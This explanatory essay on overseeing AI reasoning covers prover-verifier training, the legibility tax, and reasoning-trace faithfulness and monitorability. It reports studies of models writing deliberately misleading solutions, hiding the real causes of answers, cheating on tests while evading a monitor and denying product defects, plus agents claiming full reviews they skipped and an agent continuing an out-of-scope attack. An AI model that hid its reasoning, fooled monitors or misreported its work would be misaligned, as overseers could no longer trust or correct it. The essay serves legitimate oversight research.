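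In other solutions the arithmetic was right but the model had misread the question. In the problem about the father's age, one of the sneaky prover's solutions multiplied the child's age by 5 instead of 3, which made the daughter 15 and her father 75. A reader would have to go back to the question to find the mistake.

The researchers measured this change by having GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each wrong solution stayed very low. So the mistakes were still there, but more of the text around them was sound.

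Human judges also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes only from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, in which 10 contractors had at most one minute per solution. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some or all of the decline. They could also have improved with practice, which would have hidden part of it. The paper's abstract reports the finding without these caveats.

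### The legibility tax

The main human study gives better evidence about the helpful prover. Over the training rounds, the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly, although only a small model had scored them during training. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and the contractors could check its solutions just as well. The researchers were surprised that training for legibility to a small model also made solutions more legible to people. Developers could use such a model to train for legibility at a scale that human judges could not match.

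The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the *legibility tax*, the accuracy a system loses when it is also trained to be easy to check. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover kept half of the accuracy gained by training only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which would put the starting model at around 40%. A loss of 20 percentage points on grade-school mathematics is large, and few developers would accept it in a product unless their users valued being able to check the answers.

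### When accuracy is worth giving up

Suppose the hospital must choose between two systems for drafting letters to patients, and the administrator checks every letter. System A gets 80% of its letters right, and she accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. System B gets 95% of its letters right, and she accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. These invented rates give the following numbers for 10,000 letters.

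| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 7,600 | 9,025 |
| Right but rejected | 400 | 475 |
| Wrong but accepted | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong and rejected | 1,400 | 100 |

System B sends out 400 wrong letters instead of 600, or 4% of the total instead of 6%. It also leaves 575 rejected letters to redo instead of 1,800. If next year's letters resemble this year's and one error does about as much harm as another, the hospital should choose B.

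However, almost all of B's safety comes from the system being right. The administrator stops 70% of A's errors but only 20% of B's. Suppose the hospital introduces an unfamiliar test and both systems fall to 60% accuracy. If she accepts right and wrong letters at the same rates as before, wrong letters go out 12% of the time with A and 32% with B. B lets fewer errors through only while its error rate is less than three-eighths of A's (0.30/0.80). Since A is normally wrong 20% of the time, B has to be right more than 92.5% of the time to let fewer errors through. So the hospital needs to know B's accuracy on the letters it actually sends, and the administrator cannot learn much about that from her own checks.

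The chance that a given error gets through matters most when one error could do great harm. A letter that tells a patient to stop taking a drug she needs has a 30% chance of getting past the administrator with A and an 80% chance with B. This chance also matters most if somebody has tampered with the system, or if it produces wrong answers that are meant to be accepted. In these cases, average accuracy on ordinary letters is a poor measure of the danger.

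Rejections are also less useful with B. With A, 1,400 of the 1,800 rejected letters are wrong, so a rejection usually identifies a real mistake that the developers can learn from. With B, only 100 of 575 are wrong. An administrator who learns that more than four in five of her objections were mistaken may well stop objecting, and the share of B's errors that she catches would then fall below 20%.

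Ideally, the hospital would have a system as accurate as B and as easy to check as A, so that only 1.5% of letters would get through with an error. The legibility tax measures how far a training method falls short of that combination, so a developer can try to reduce that shortfall instead of choosing between the two systems.

### How far the 2024 experiment reaches

Kirchner and colleagues needed the right answer to every training problem to train the verifier and to compute the rewards for both provers. This is reasonable for word problems, but oversight is hardest where nobody knows the answers. The researchers hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers would keep doing so on other problems, but they did not test this.

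Training also checked only the final answer against the answer key, so a solution with a bad argument counted as right if its answer happened to be correct. The contractors, however, had to judge the reasoning. Bad arguments rarely lead to correct answers in grade-school problems, such as finding a number of gallons, but they do so more often when there are only a few possible answers, such as approving or refusing a treatment.

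The time limit is the weakest part of the comparison with real oversight. The contractors could have solved most of these problems in a few minutes, so the researchers used the limit to simulate a lack of expertise. Some of the effect may therefore come from length alone, since a long solution takes longer to read even if it is clear. A cleaner layout would help the contractors finish in 45 seconds, but the administrator would still not know what half-life means.

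The researchers list other limits. They used one easy dataset with fairly standard solutions and tuned few of the training settings. Their method does not suit judgements that rest on tacit knowledge. They also say their estimate of the legibility tax may be too pessimistic, because their helpful prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

### Evidence since 2024

Later experiments have also found this trade-off, though its size varies a lot. Kim and Lee repeated a similar training procedure with two small public models on grade-school problems. Before training, the prover solved 9.6% of the test problems. Training it only for correctness raised this to 57.0%, while the prover-verifier game raised it to only 22.3%. The game kept about a quarter of the gain, compared with half in the OpenAI experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, because Kim and Lee's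 models were much weaker and their verifier was about a fifth of the prover's size, a far larger proportion than in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that the loss may be partly because the prover had no room to reason before it wrote the solution. When they left the solver unchanged and trained a separate model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, accuracy stayed at 56.9%. They did not test whether people found either set of solutions easier to check.

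Kim and Lee also object that the definition of completeness requires the prover to be right every time. A system that gets one question in five wrong could still give checkable solutions to the other four. Their own definition requires only that the verifier accept every right solution the prover writes. This seems better for oversight because it separates how often a system is right from whether an overseer can tell, and the two clearly differ for System A in the hospital example.

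Training on outcomes can make reasoning harder to follow on some tasks and easier on others. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final result. They measured whether a second model gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning as when it also saw the question. By this measure, the reasoning became less informative on 17 of the 40 tasks. It became more informative on some geometry problems, because the model wrote out slopes and equations. On a task about rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

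Yu and colleagues then added a reward for informative reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. In another experiment, on eight tasks where the reasoning had been least informative, they first trained the model on a few dozen to a few hundred worked explanations from a stronger model. Its reasoning became much more informative, and its final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. This is good evidence that clearer reasoning does not always reduce accuracy, at least when a model has not yet learned a good method. But the second model, which read the reasoning, was more capable than the model that wrote it, so they measured whether the reasoning was complete, and a less expert reader might still have been unable to follow it. They also did not measure whether anyone could spot a wrong solution.

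Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used weaker readers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models, and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the small models less, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for how much its traces helped. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was the third most accurate model and wrote the traces that helped most. Since different companies trained these models in different ways, the comparison cannot show that training for correctness caused the difference.

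Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether traces were right or wrong. On competition mathematics, the traces that had been most helpful were much easier to judge. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once they accounted for trace length. They think the small models lacked the scientific facts, which a reader cannot work out from the trace alone. If that is right, clear writing helps an overseer most when she could in principle redo each step, and much less when the steps rest on knowledge she doesn't have. That would limit how far the result with the 45-second contractors extends to the administrator and the antibiotic.

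All three studies used models as readers, so they do not show whether human judges would benefit again. They also do not test a verifier that can ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the theory to several provers and verifiers that exchange messages, and Kirchner and colleagues expect multiple exchanges to make training more efficient. An overseer unsure about 1,150/400 would probably find the mistake sooner if she could ask the system to show the division.

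Work on harder mathematics has focused on grading. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one false claim in the middle of a proof, every later step can still be valid on its own terms, with nothing on the surface to reveal the error. The sneaky prover makes similar errors late in training, but here they arise without anyone asking for them. The study uses First Proof, a set of unpublished research questions. The mathematicians who wrote the questions graded the answers themselves, which is reliable but slow.

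Some researchers are therefore training models to do more of the grading. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that training graders on proofs with deliberately inserted errors brings their marks closer to those of experts. This gain is close to the one the OpenAI verifier got from training against the sneaky prover, but on much harder problems. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that led the model Luna-6 to accept up to 2.5 times fewer flawed written proofs. For proofs that relied on computer code, the procedure raised agreement between AI and human graders from 54.2% to 63.3%, so they still disagreed on more than a third of cases. Neither project measures whether training for correct answers had made the proofs harder to grade.

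## Whether an explanation reports the reasoning behind the answer

The system wrote the tally for the administrator, and the tally may not show how the system reached 2%. The reasoning trace is closer to the source of the answer, but the model didn't write it for her, and she may struggle to read it. Experiments since 2025 have found that both kinds of text can leave out what decided the answer, though the trace usually reveals more.

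### Rewriting a finished solution

To avoid the legibility tax, Kim and Lee used a separate model, which they call the *translator*, to rewrite the solutions of another model, the *solver*. The translator produces its explanation entirely after the fact. They call the method a *decoupled* prover-verifier game because the solver has to get the answer right and the translator has to make the solution checkable.

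The translator trains in two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer. The sneaky translator is told the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that reaches a different answer. Kim and Lee prove that if the verifier commits to its method first and neither side can then do better, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the checking is complete and sound.

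Translation barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee used no human judges, though, so the evidence that the translations are easier to check comes from the verifier's scores and from reading samples.

They count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, regardless of the reasoning. By that measure, 99.8% of the translations were faithful. The prompt tells the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. A translator that replaced the solver's argument with a neater one would therefore not lose any reward.

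One of their samples shows how the text can change. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver wrote out 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave the 42 and the 126 and then "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126. Neither translator's solution shows the addition, which would tell them apart. That step is easy here, but on a harder problem, a reader who couldn't do the missing step would have no way to choose between the two solutions.

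A replacement argument does no harm if the reader can check all of it. The tally establishes the 2% regardless of where the figure came from, just as a valid proof establishes a theorem. The written argument can also differ from the verified one in research mathematics, as in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

An explanation that doesn't report the solver's reasoning does more harm when the overseer uses it to judge what the system will do next. Suppose the solver recommends a steady drip for piperacillin because it follows a crude rule that intensive-care patients get all antibiotics by drip. The translator instead gives the correct argument, that the drug's level should stay above a threshold. The administrator rightly approves the drip, but concludes that the system understands which drugs need a steady level. When it later recommends a drip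 for gentamicin, this mistaken belief gives her a reason to trust the recommendation, even though the solver's rule doesn't distinguish between antibiotics.

### When the solver is wrong

The solver got about 440 of the 1,024 test problems wrong, and the translator kept the solver's answer on all but about two of the 1,024. A translation that reported the solver's reasoning would include its mistakes, so a reader could find them. The translator isn't rewarded for this. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version, a translation that keeps the solver's answer earns a higher reward the more convincing it is, even if the answer is wrong. They acknowledge that in such cases both translators are meant to trick the verifier.

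The researchers used a different reward in training. The translator writes four solutions to each problem, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores so that the average is 0. The table uses invented scores to show the rewards for four translations that all keep the solver's answer.

| Verifier's score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
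| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing translation sensibly gets a lower reward than the one just above average, but the two translations that the verifier doubts get the lowest rewards. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three, so the most convincing translation of the wrong answer, with −1.2 against an average of −1.4, still becomes slightly more likely. The translator therefore has no incentive to make a wrong answer look doubtful. The protection has to come from the verifier, which, unlike a hospital administrator, has trained on thousands of wrong solutions.

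### Planting a hint

To test whether a reasoning trace is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. They usually add a hint to the question, find cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its trace mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, and Chen, Benton and colleagues applied it to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

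Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that somebody had obtained it from the answer key without permission. The hinted answer was always wrong. Models switched to it in 10,276 cases, and a judge model classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not clearly higher for larger ones.

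How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. This matters for oversight because overseers often apply social pressure. If the administrator writes "I assume this is about 95%?" and the system agrees, her remark may be the reason, and it is one of the influences a trace is least likely to mention.

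These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements and that the model may have changed in the meantime. His two ways of classifying the same traces also disagreed. For the professor hint, a method that started with a keyword search found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases, while a judge model that had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint found them in 53.9%. A model that writes "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" and then picks B has mentioned the hint without reporting its influence on the answer.

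Most earlier studies also put the hint in the user's message. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) indicates that placement matters too. Developers can put instructions in a system prompt, which an overseer may never see, so the usual test may miss some of the influences she most wants to know about.

Overseers normally read the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the reasoning trace does. By a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. It may be partly because answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody asked the models how they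 reached them. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

### Asking the model why

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an overseer asks a model for the reasoning behind its answer. They asked three openly available models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where the answer nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning trace, worded as the model's own thought, that gave a reason to leave him out. The extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. A milder one was that pseudoscientists had misused his name.

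Across 50 such questions, the inserted reason cut the share of lists containing the expected item from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the version of the reason. So the trace does affect the answer, at least when the text in it is this blunt. The researchers then asked each model why it had left the item out. With the extreme reason, DeepSeek-R1 gave the real cause 5.1% of the time, Qwen3-235B 17.9% and Qwen3-8B 1.0%. With the milder reason, the rates rose to 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. Otherwise the models gave more respectable reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

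DeepSeek-R1's rates may be too low because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every altered run, including those in which the model listed the item anyway and had no omission to explain. The milder reason failed to remove the item 43.6% of the time, so the model could have given the real cause for more than half of its actual omissions. The inserted sentence is also artificial, and a model may treat it differently from its own reasoning. But with the extreme reason, the gap is too large for these caveats to explain. In this experiment, the real reason was readable in the trace, and the explanation written afterwards usually replaced it with a better-sounding one.

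Real reasoning traces rarely contain a sentence that obviously decides the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a method from Du and colleagues to measure how often any passage does. They stopped a trace at successive points, had the model continue many times from each, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained at least one such passage. For a smaller model making ethical judgements, only 15% did. In the rest, the answer may have emerged through many small shifts, or the model may have been almost certain to give that answer before it wrote anything. In the second case, the trace would be a poor guide to where the answer came from, however carefully an overseer read it.

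### Whether people can read the traces

People also find raw traces tiring. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 participants rate reasoning about short factual questions, with each person seeing one type of text. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well participants felt they understood the reasoning, compared with 4.55 for short summaries of those traces and 4.27 for explanations written afterwards. The raw traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, while the other two scored a little under 3.

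The participants did not have to find mistakes, so the study measures how easy the texts felt to follow, which is only part of legibility. A smooth summary of bad reasoning might have scored just as well. The researchers also trained four small models on each type of text, and three of them were most accurate when trained on the raw traces. A related paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), found that models sometimes learned more from incorrect traces than from correct ones. It concludes that explanations for users need a separate objective or module. Kim and Lee's translator is one such module, but it can lose the original reasoning.

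The vocabulary of a reasoning trace can also drift from standard English. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports an interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads the traces of leading models for the safety organisation Apollo Research. He said words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more common in traces during training. He estimated that they kept roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and otherwise he couldn't tell what they meant. He thinks this happens because nothing in training pushes the trace towards standard English. This is one reader's estimate, reported second-hand, but his explanation fits training that rewards only the final answer.

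Summaries would spare the overseer this, but the article also describes a study in which they made the tone of the original more positive. Where a model had written that a task was annoying, the summary expressed excitement about the challenge. The amount of text is also a problem. In one safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the traces came to about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the institute had a model pick out the important passages.

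### Whether a weaker reader can use a trace

Roytburg and colleagues measured a trace's readability, which they call *weak-to-strong legibility*, by how much the trace helped a weaker model. The score is the weaker model's average accuracy over openings of every length from the trace. More accurate models tended to produce traces with lower scores.

A trace could score well just by stating the answer in its first line, so the researchers added a second score for how evenly the small model's successes were spread along the trace. They also recalculated the ranking without the portions in which the correct answer had already appeared, and it changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.84.

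Longer traces helped more, although length did not explain the whole ranking. Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open models, wrote 686 tokens on average and came seventh of 12 for helpfulness. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens and came second, although it was only the eighth most accurate. But a trace that long is a serious burden for a person. At about three-quarters of a word per token, it takes around 18 minutes to read, and the administrator had 15 minutes for the whole decision about the antibiotic.

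The small models were also worse at judging errors that arose naturally than errors the researchers had planted. Roytburg and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1, combining how many wrong traces they caught with how many of their objections were justified. On GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces, one small judge scored 0.83 with planted errors and 0.47 with natural ones. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, it scored 0.90 with planted errors and 0.85 with natural ones. On law-school logic puzzles, judges raised fewer false alarms about the more helpful traces but did not catch more of the errors. An overseer who judged the same way would waste less time on groundless objections but still approve about as many wrong answers.

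OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to continue the trend. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave Astra's traces on competition mathematics to other models. Strong models came close to Astra's accuracy, but weaker ones, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, fell short. The paper suggests that the most capable models write the most compressed traces, omitting steps that a weaker reader can't reconstruct. It predicts that restoring those steps would recover most of the benefit for weak readers and make little difference to strong ones. Restoring them would be a good test for a translator, because it would have to expand the original reasoning and could not substitute its own argument.

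A readable trace is not necessarily faithful. If a small model can finish the problem from the trace, the steps are good enough to reach the answer, but the stronger model may have used different reasoning.

### Monitoring for misconduct

A trace can leave out some of what influenced an answer and still warn an overseer that something is wrong. *Monitorability* is how well someone who reads a trace can predict what the model does. VandeHei and Allen quote the trace of one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and then decided to continue. A lawyer who knew nothing about computer security would see the problem at once, although she couldn't tell whether the attack would work. The expertise gap matters less when an overseer reads a trace for warning signs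 than when she checks a technical argument.

GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the evidence comes largely from tests that told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the drop appears at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone probably don't explain it. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says auditors need methods beyond reading traces.

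Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the model runs text through some of its layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of its work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared this would set a precedent for later models, even if it did not make Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist to lead an industry standard on readable traces. The standard would have to cover model design as well as training, because no training reward can make a trace include steps that the model never writes down.

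### Training the trace or leaving it alone

Developers could reward models for writing traces that people find clear and reassuring, but a model can earn that reward by changing what it writes while reasoning and acting as before. In an extreme case, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to write programs that passed the visible tests while keeping its trace from alarming a monitor. The model cheated on 86.3% of tasks, writing programs that failed further tests it had not seen, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

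Even if developers leave the wording of traces alone, other pressures change it. Long traces are expensive, so companies have a reason to reward short ones. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with such a reward and had another model rate its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The loss was modest, but it came after only 200 steps of training that wasn't meant to hide anything.

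They then tried a reward that measures how much a trace helps predict the answer that follows, without specifying how the trace should read. Suppose the model writes four traces for one question, and the answer it gave after the first has a probability of 80% given that trace but 20%, 10% and 10% given the others. The average is 30%, so the first trace earns the logarithm of 0.8/0.3, about 0.98, divided by the length of the answer. If the answer were equally likely after every trace, the trace would earn nothing. Training concentrates on the least informative traces. A penalty for changing which answers follow a given trace discourages the model from developing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

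This recovered much of what was lost in the other training. The cheating model cheated on 26.6% of tasks instead of 86.3%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, with few false alarms. Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers and obscure this in its trace. After the method was applied, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials instead of 39.5%. For the compressed model, the method restored 56.3% of the lost quality on science questions and kept about 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 23.6% of the lost quality.

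These results weaken the dilemma, since they show that developers can train a trace to be more informative without rewarding it for looking good. But the researchers created the faults themselves, so the method may work less well on faults that arise naturally. Much of the cheating model's improvement also came from switching to honest programs, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

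The reward also doesn't help with the expertise gap. Like a reward for correct answers, it doesn't favour the tally over the line of log-odds, and a trace that merely states the answer could also earn a high reward. The administrator would still need a translation, and somebody would have to compare it with the trace. The hospital's statistician could do this for a sample of letters, looking for steps that appear in only one of the two texts. Kim and Lee could add a similar comparison to their translator's reward, which at present wouldn't distinguish the leaflet from the tally.

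## How simplifying an explanation can hide its flaws

Any version of the reasoning that the administrator can read in 15 minutes leaves out or alters some of the original steps. This does no harm if those steps were sound, but if one was wrong, she may read a tidy argument for a wrong answer and find nothing to object to. How the error gets hidden depends on how the system shortened the text.

### Four ways to lose an error

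The simplest way that simplifying an explanation can hide its flaws is by dropping conditions. In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports that Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. If a hospital then chose dulaglutide over another drug for years of treatment, the trial wouldn't support that choice, but the summary leaves out the trial's length and placebo comparison, which would show why.

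A summary can also hide uncertainty. Another trial in the same study concerned an operation that reroutes blood through the veins of patients who might otherwise lose a leg. The researchers concluded that it was safe and "could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "safe and effective" and said it had significant benefits in saving limbs. A reader of the summary can't see that the researchers had concluded only that surgeons could perform the operation safely, not that patients did better because of it. An abstract may also leave out some of a paper's doubt before a model summarizes it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, though it tested only one model and a small set of journals.

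Sometimes the system replaces its real argument with an easier one. Suppose it claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0. Its full argument is that no prime smaller than 41 ever divides n² + n + 41, so the number must be prime. The first part is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A careful reader could see this by thinking of 41 × 41 = 1,681, which has no prime factor smaller than 41 and is the formula's value when n is 40. In the simplified version, the system writes, "Try it. You get 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61, and they are all prime." The reader can check each of these numbers and will find no mistake, because the simplified version leaves out the faulty step.

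*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) lists a milder form of this, in which the simplified text keeps only one of two independent arguments. This can make the case look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on which argument is kept. In an interview for Examining Ethics' *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that demands for transparency push experts to act "within the range of public understanding". An AI system that has to satisfy the administrator might likewise come to favour recommendations with easily understood arguments over better ones that are harder to explain.

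Finally, an analogy can hold for one case and fail for the next. The bath with the open drain was the wrong analogy for gentamicin, but it can also fail for a drug it seems to fit. The body can remove phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, only up to a maximum rate. With invented but plausible numbers, the level in the blood settles at 4 × dose/(500 − dose) milligrams per litre, so a patient on 400 mg a day has a level of 16. Doctors usually aim for 10 to 20. Suppose the system wants a level of 18 and recommends 450 mg, on the assumption that the level rises in proportion to the dose. A pharmacist who read that assumption would reject it, because the level would actually reach 36. The administrator instead reads that opening the tap a little makes the water settle a little higher. Because this is true of baths, the dangerous assumption looks like common sense.

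### One faulty step in thirty

Shortening an explanation can make its errors harder to catch. Suppose an argument has 30 steps, one of them faulty, and a summary includes 6 steps chosen at random. The summary includes the faulty step 20% of the time. If its reader catches the error in 70% of those cases, she catches it 14% of the time overall. A tired reader of all 30 steps might read each one less carefully and still catch the error 40% of the time. To match that, the summary would have to include the faulty step about 57% of the time.

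Even a writer with no wish to mislead will tend to leave out the steps that are hard to explain, rather than choosing steps at random, and mistakes may be more common in those steps. Suppose 10 of the 30 steps are hard to explain, the faulty step is among them 80% of the time, and the summary covers one hard step and five easy ones. The summary then includes the faulty step 13% of the time, and the reader catches the error in about 9% of cases.

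If the writer knows where the fault is and wants the argument accepted, the 20% can fall to zero, and then even a careful reader has no chance of catching the fault. Errors confined to a single step, like the sneaky prover's later ones, are the easiest to leave out.

This arithmetic is slightly too pessimistic, because a reader may notice the gap left by a missing step. But noticing it takes some knowledge of how the argument should go, and participants in Xuan and colleagues' study often missed such gaps.

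### Summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models drop conditions without being asked. They collected 4,900 summaries that 10 models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each model's summaries with the original texts.

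Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. Asking the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised these numbers to 93, 80 and 87. Unlike the other models' summaries, those from Anthropic's Claude models were not significantly broader than the abstracts, and asking for accuracy lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's number from 31 to 24. Reducing the randomness of the models' output also made broad conclusions less common.

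For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with summaries by medical experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, but the share of summaries with a broad conclusion differed by a smaller factor. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, these odds would imply that about 68% of the models' summaries did.

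The count includes some changes that would mislead few people, such as turning "did not result in" into "does not increase". The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and they tested the models in early 2025 or before. A summary that is broader than its source may still be correct, but readers can't tell from the summary alone.

A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), examined how readers interpret such claims. It showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a flat statement ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated how widely it applied and how credible it was. Laypeople rated the flat statements as more widely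 applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still.

This makes checking summaries harder than it looks. A scientist who approves "statins reduce the risk" may fill in the missing limits from her own knowledge, while the administrator reads the same words as a claim about nearly everyone. The hospital's statistician could therefore approve a sentence as accurate and still leave the administrator with a false belief.

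### Agents reporting on their own work

An overseer of AI agents often reads only the agent's final report, a summary of perhaps hundreds of actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents disclose in such reports what they left undone. The team asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, for instance to audit a billing service's security or vet mathematical proofs before sign-off. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers planted defects in the files and checked the action logs to see which files each agent had opened. A single distinctive line was enough to count a file as opened.

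| What happened | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews, and in 80.4% of those they claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Of the 988 reports with no admitted gap, 63% came from incomplete reviews. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so they usually missed the defects in files they skipped. They missed the most defects in the reviews where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reports knew to look further.

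More capable models were not clearly more candid. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents made it more complete, but when files still went unread, 83% to 100% of the reports did not disclose it, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete, since a grader who can't see the gap may mark down an agent that admits it. They designed the five tasks to demand thoroughness because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

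Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of 339 claims on which the agent conceded after a user challenged it, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. This second figure leaves out errors that users never noticed.

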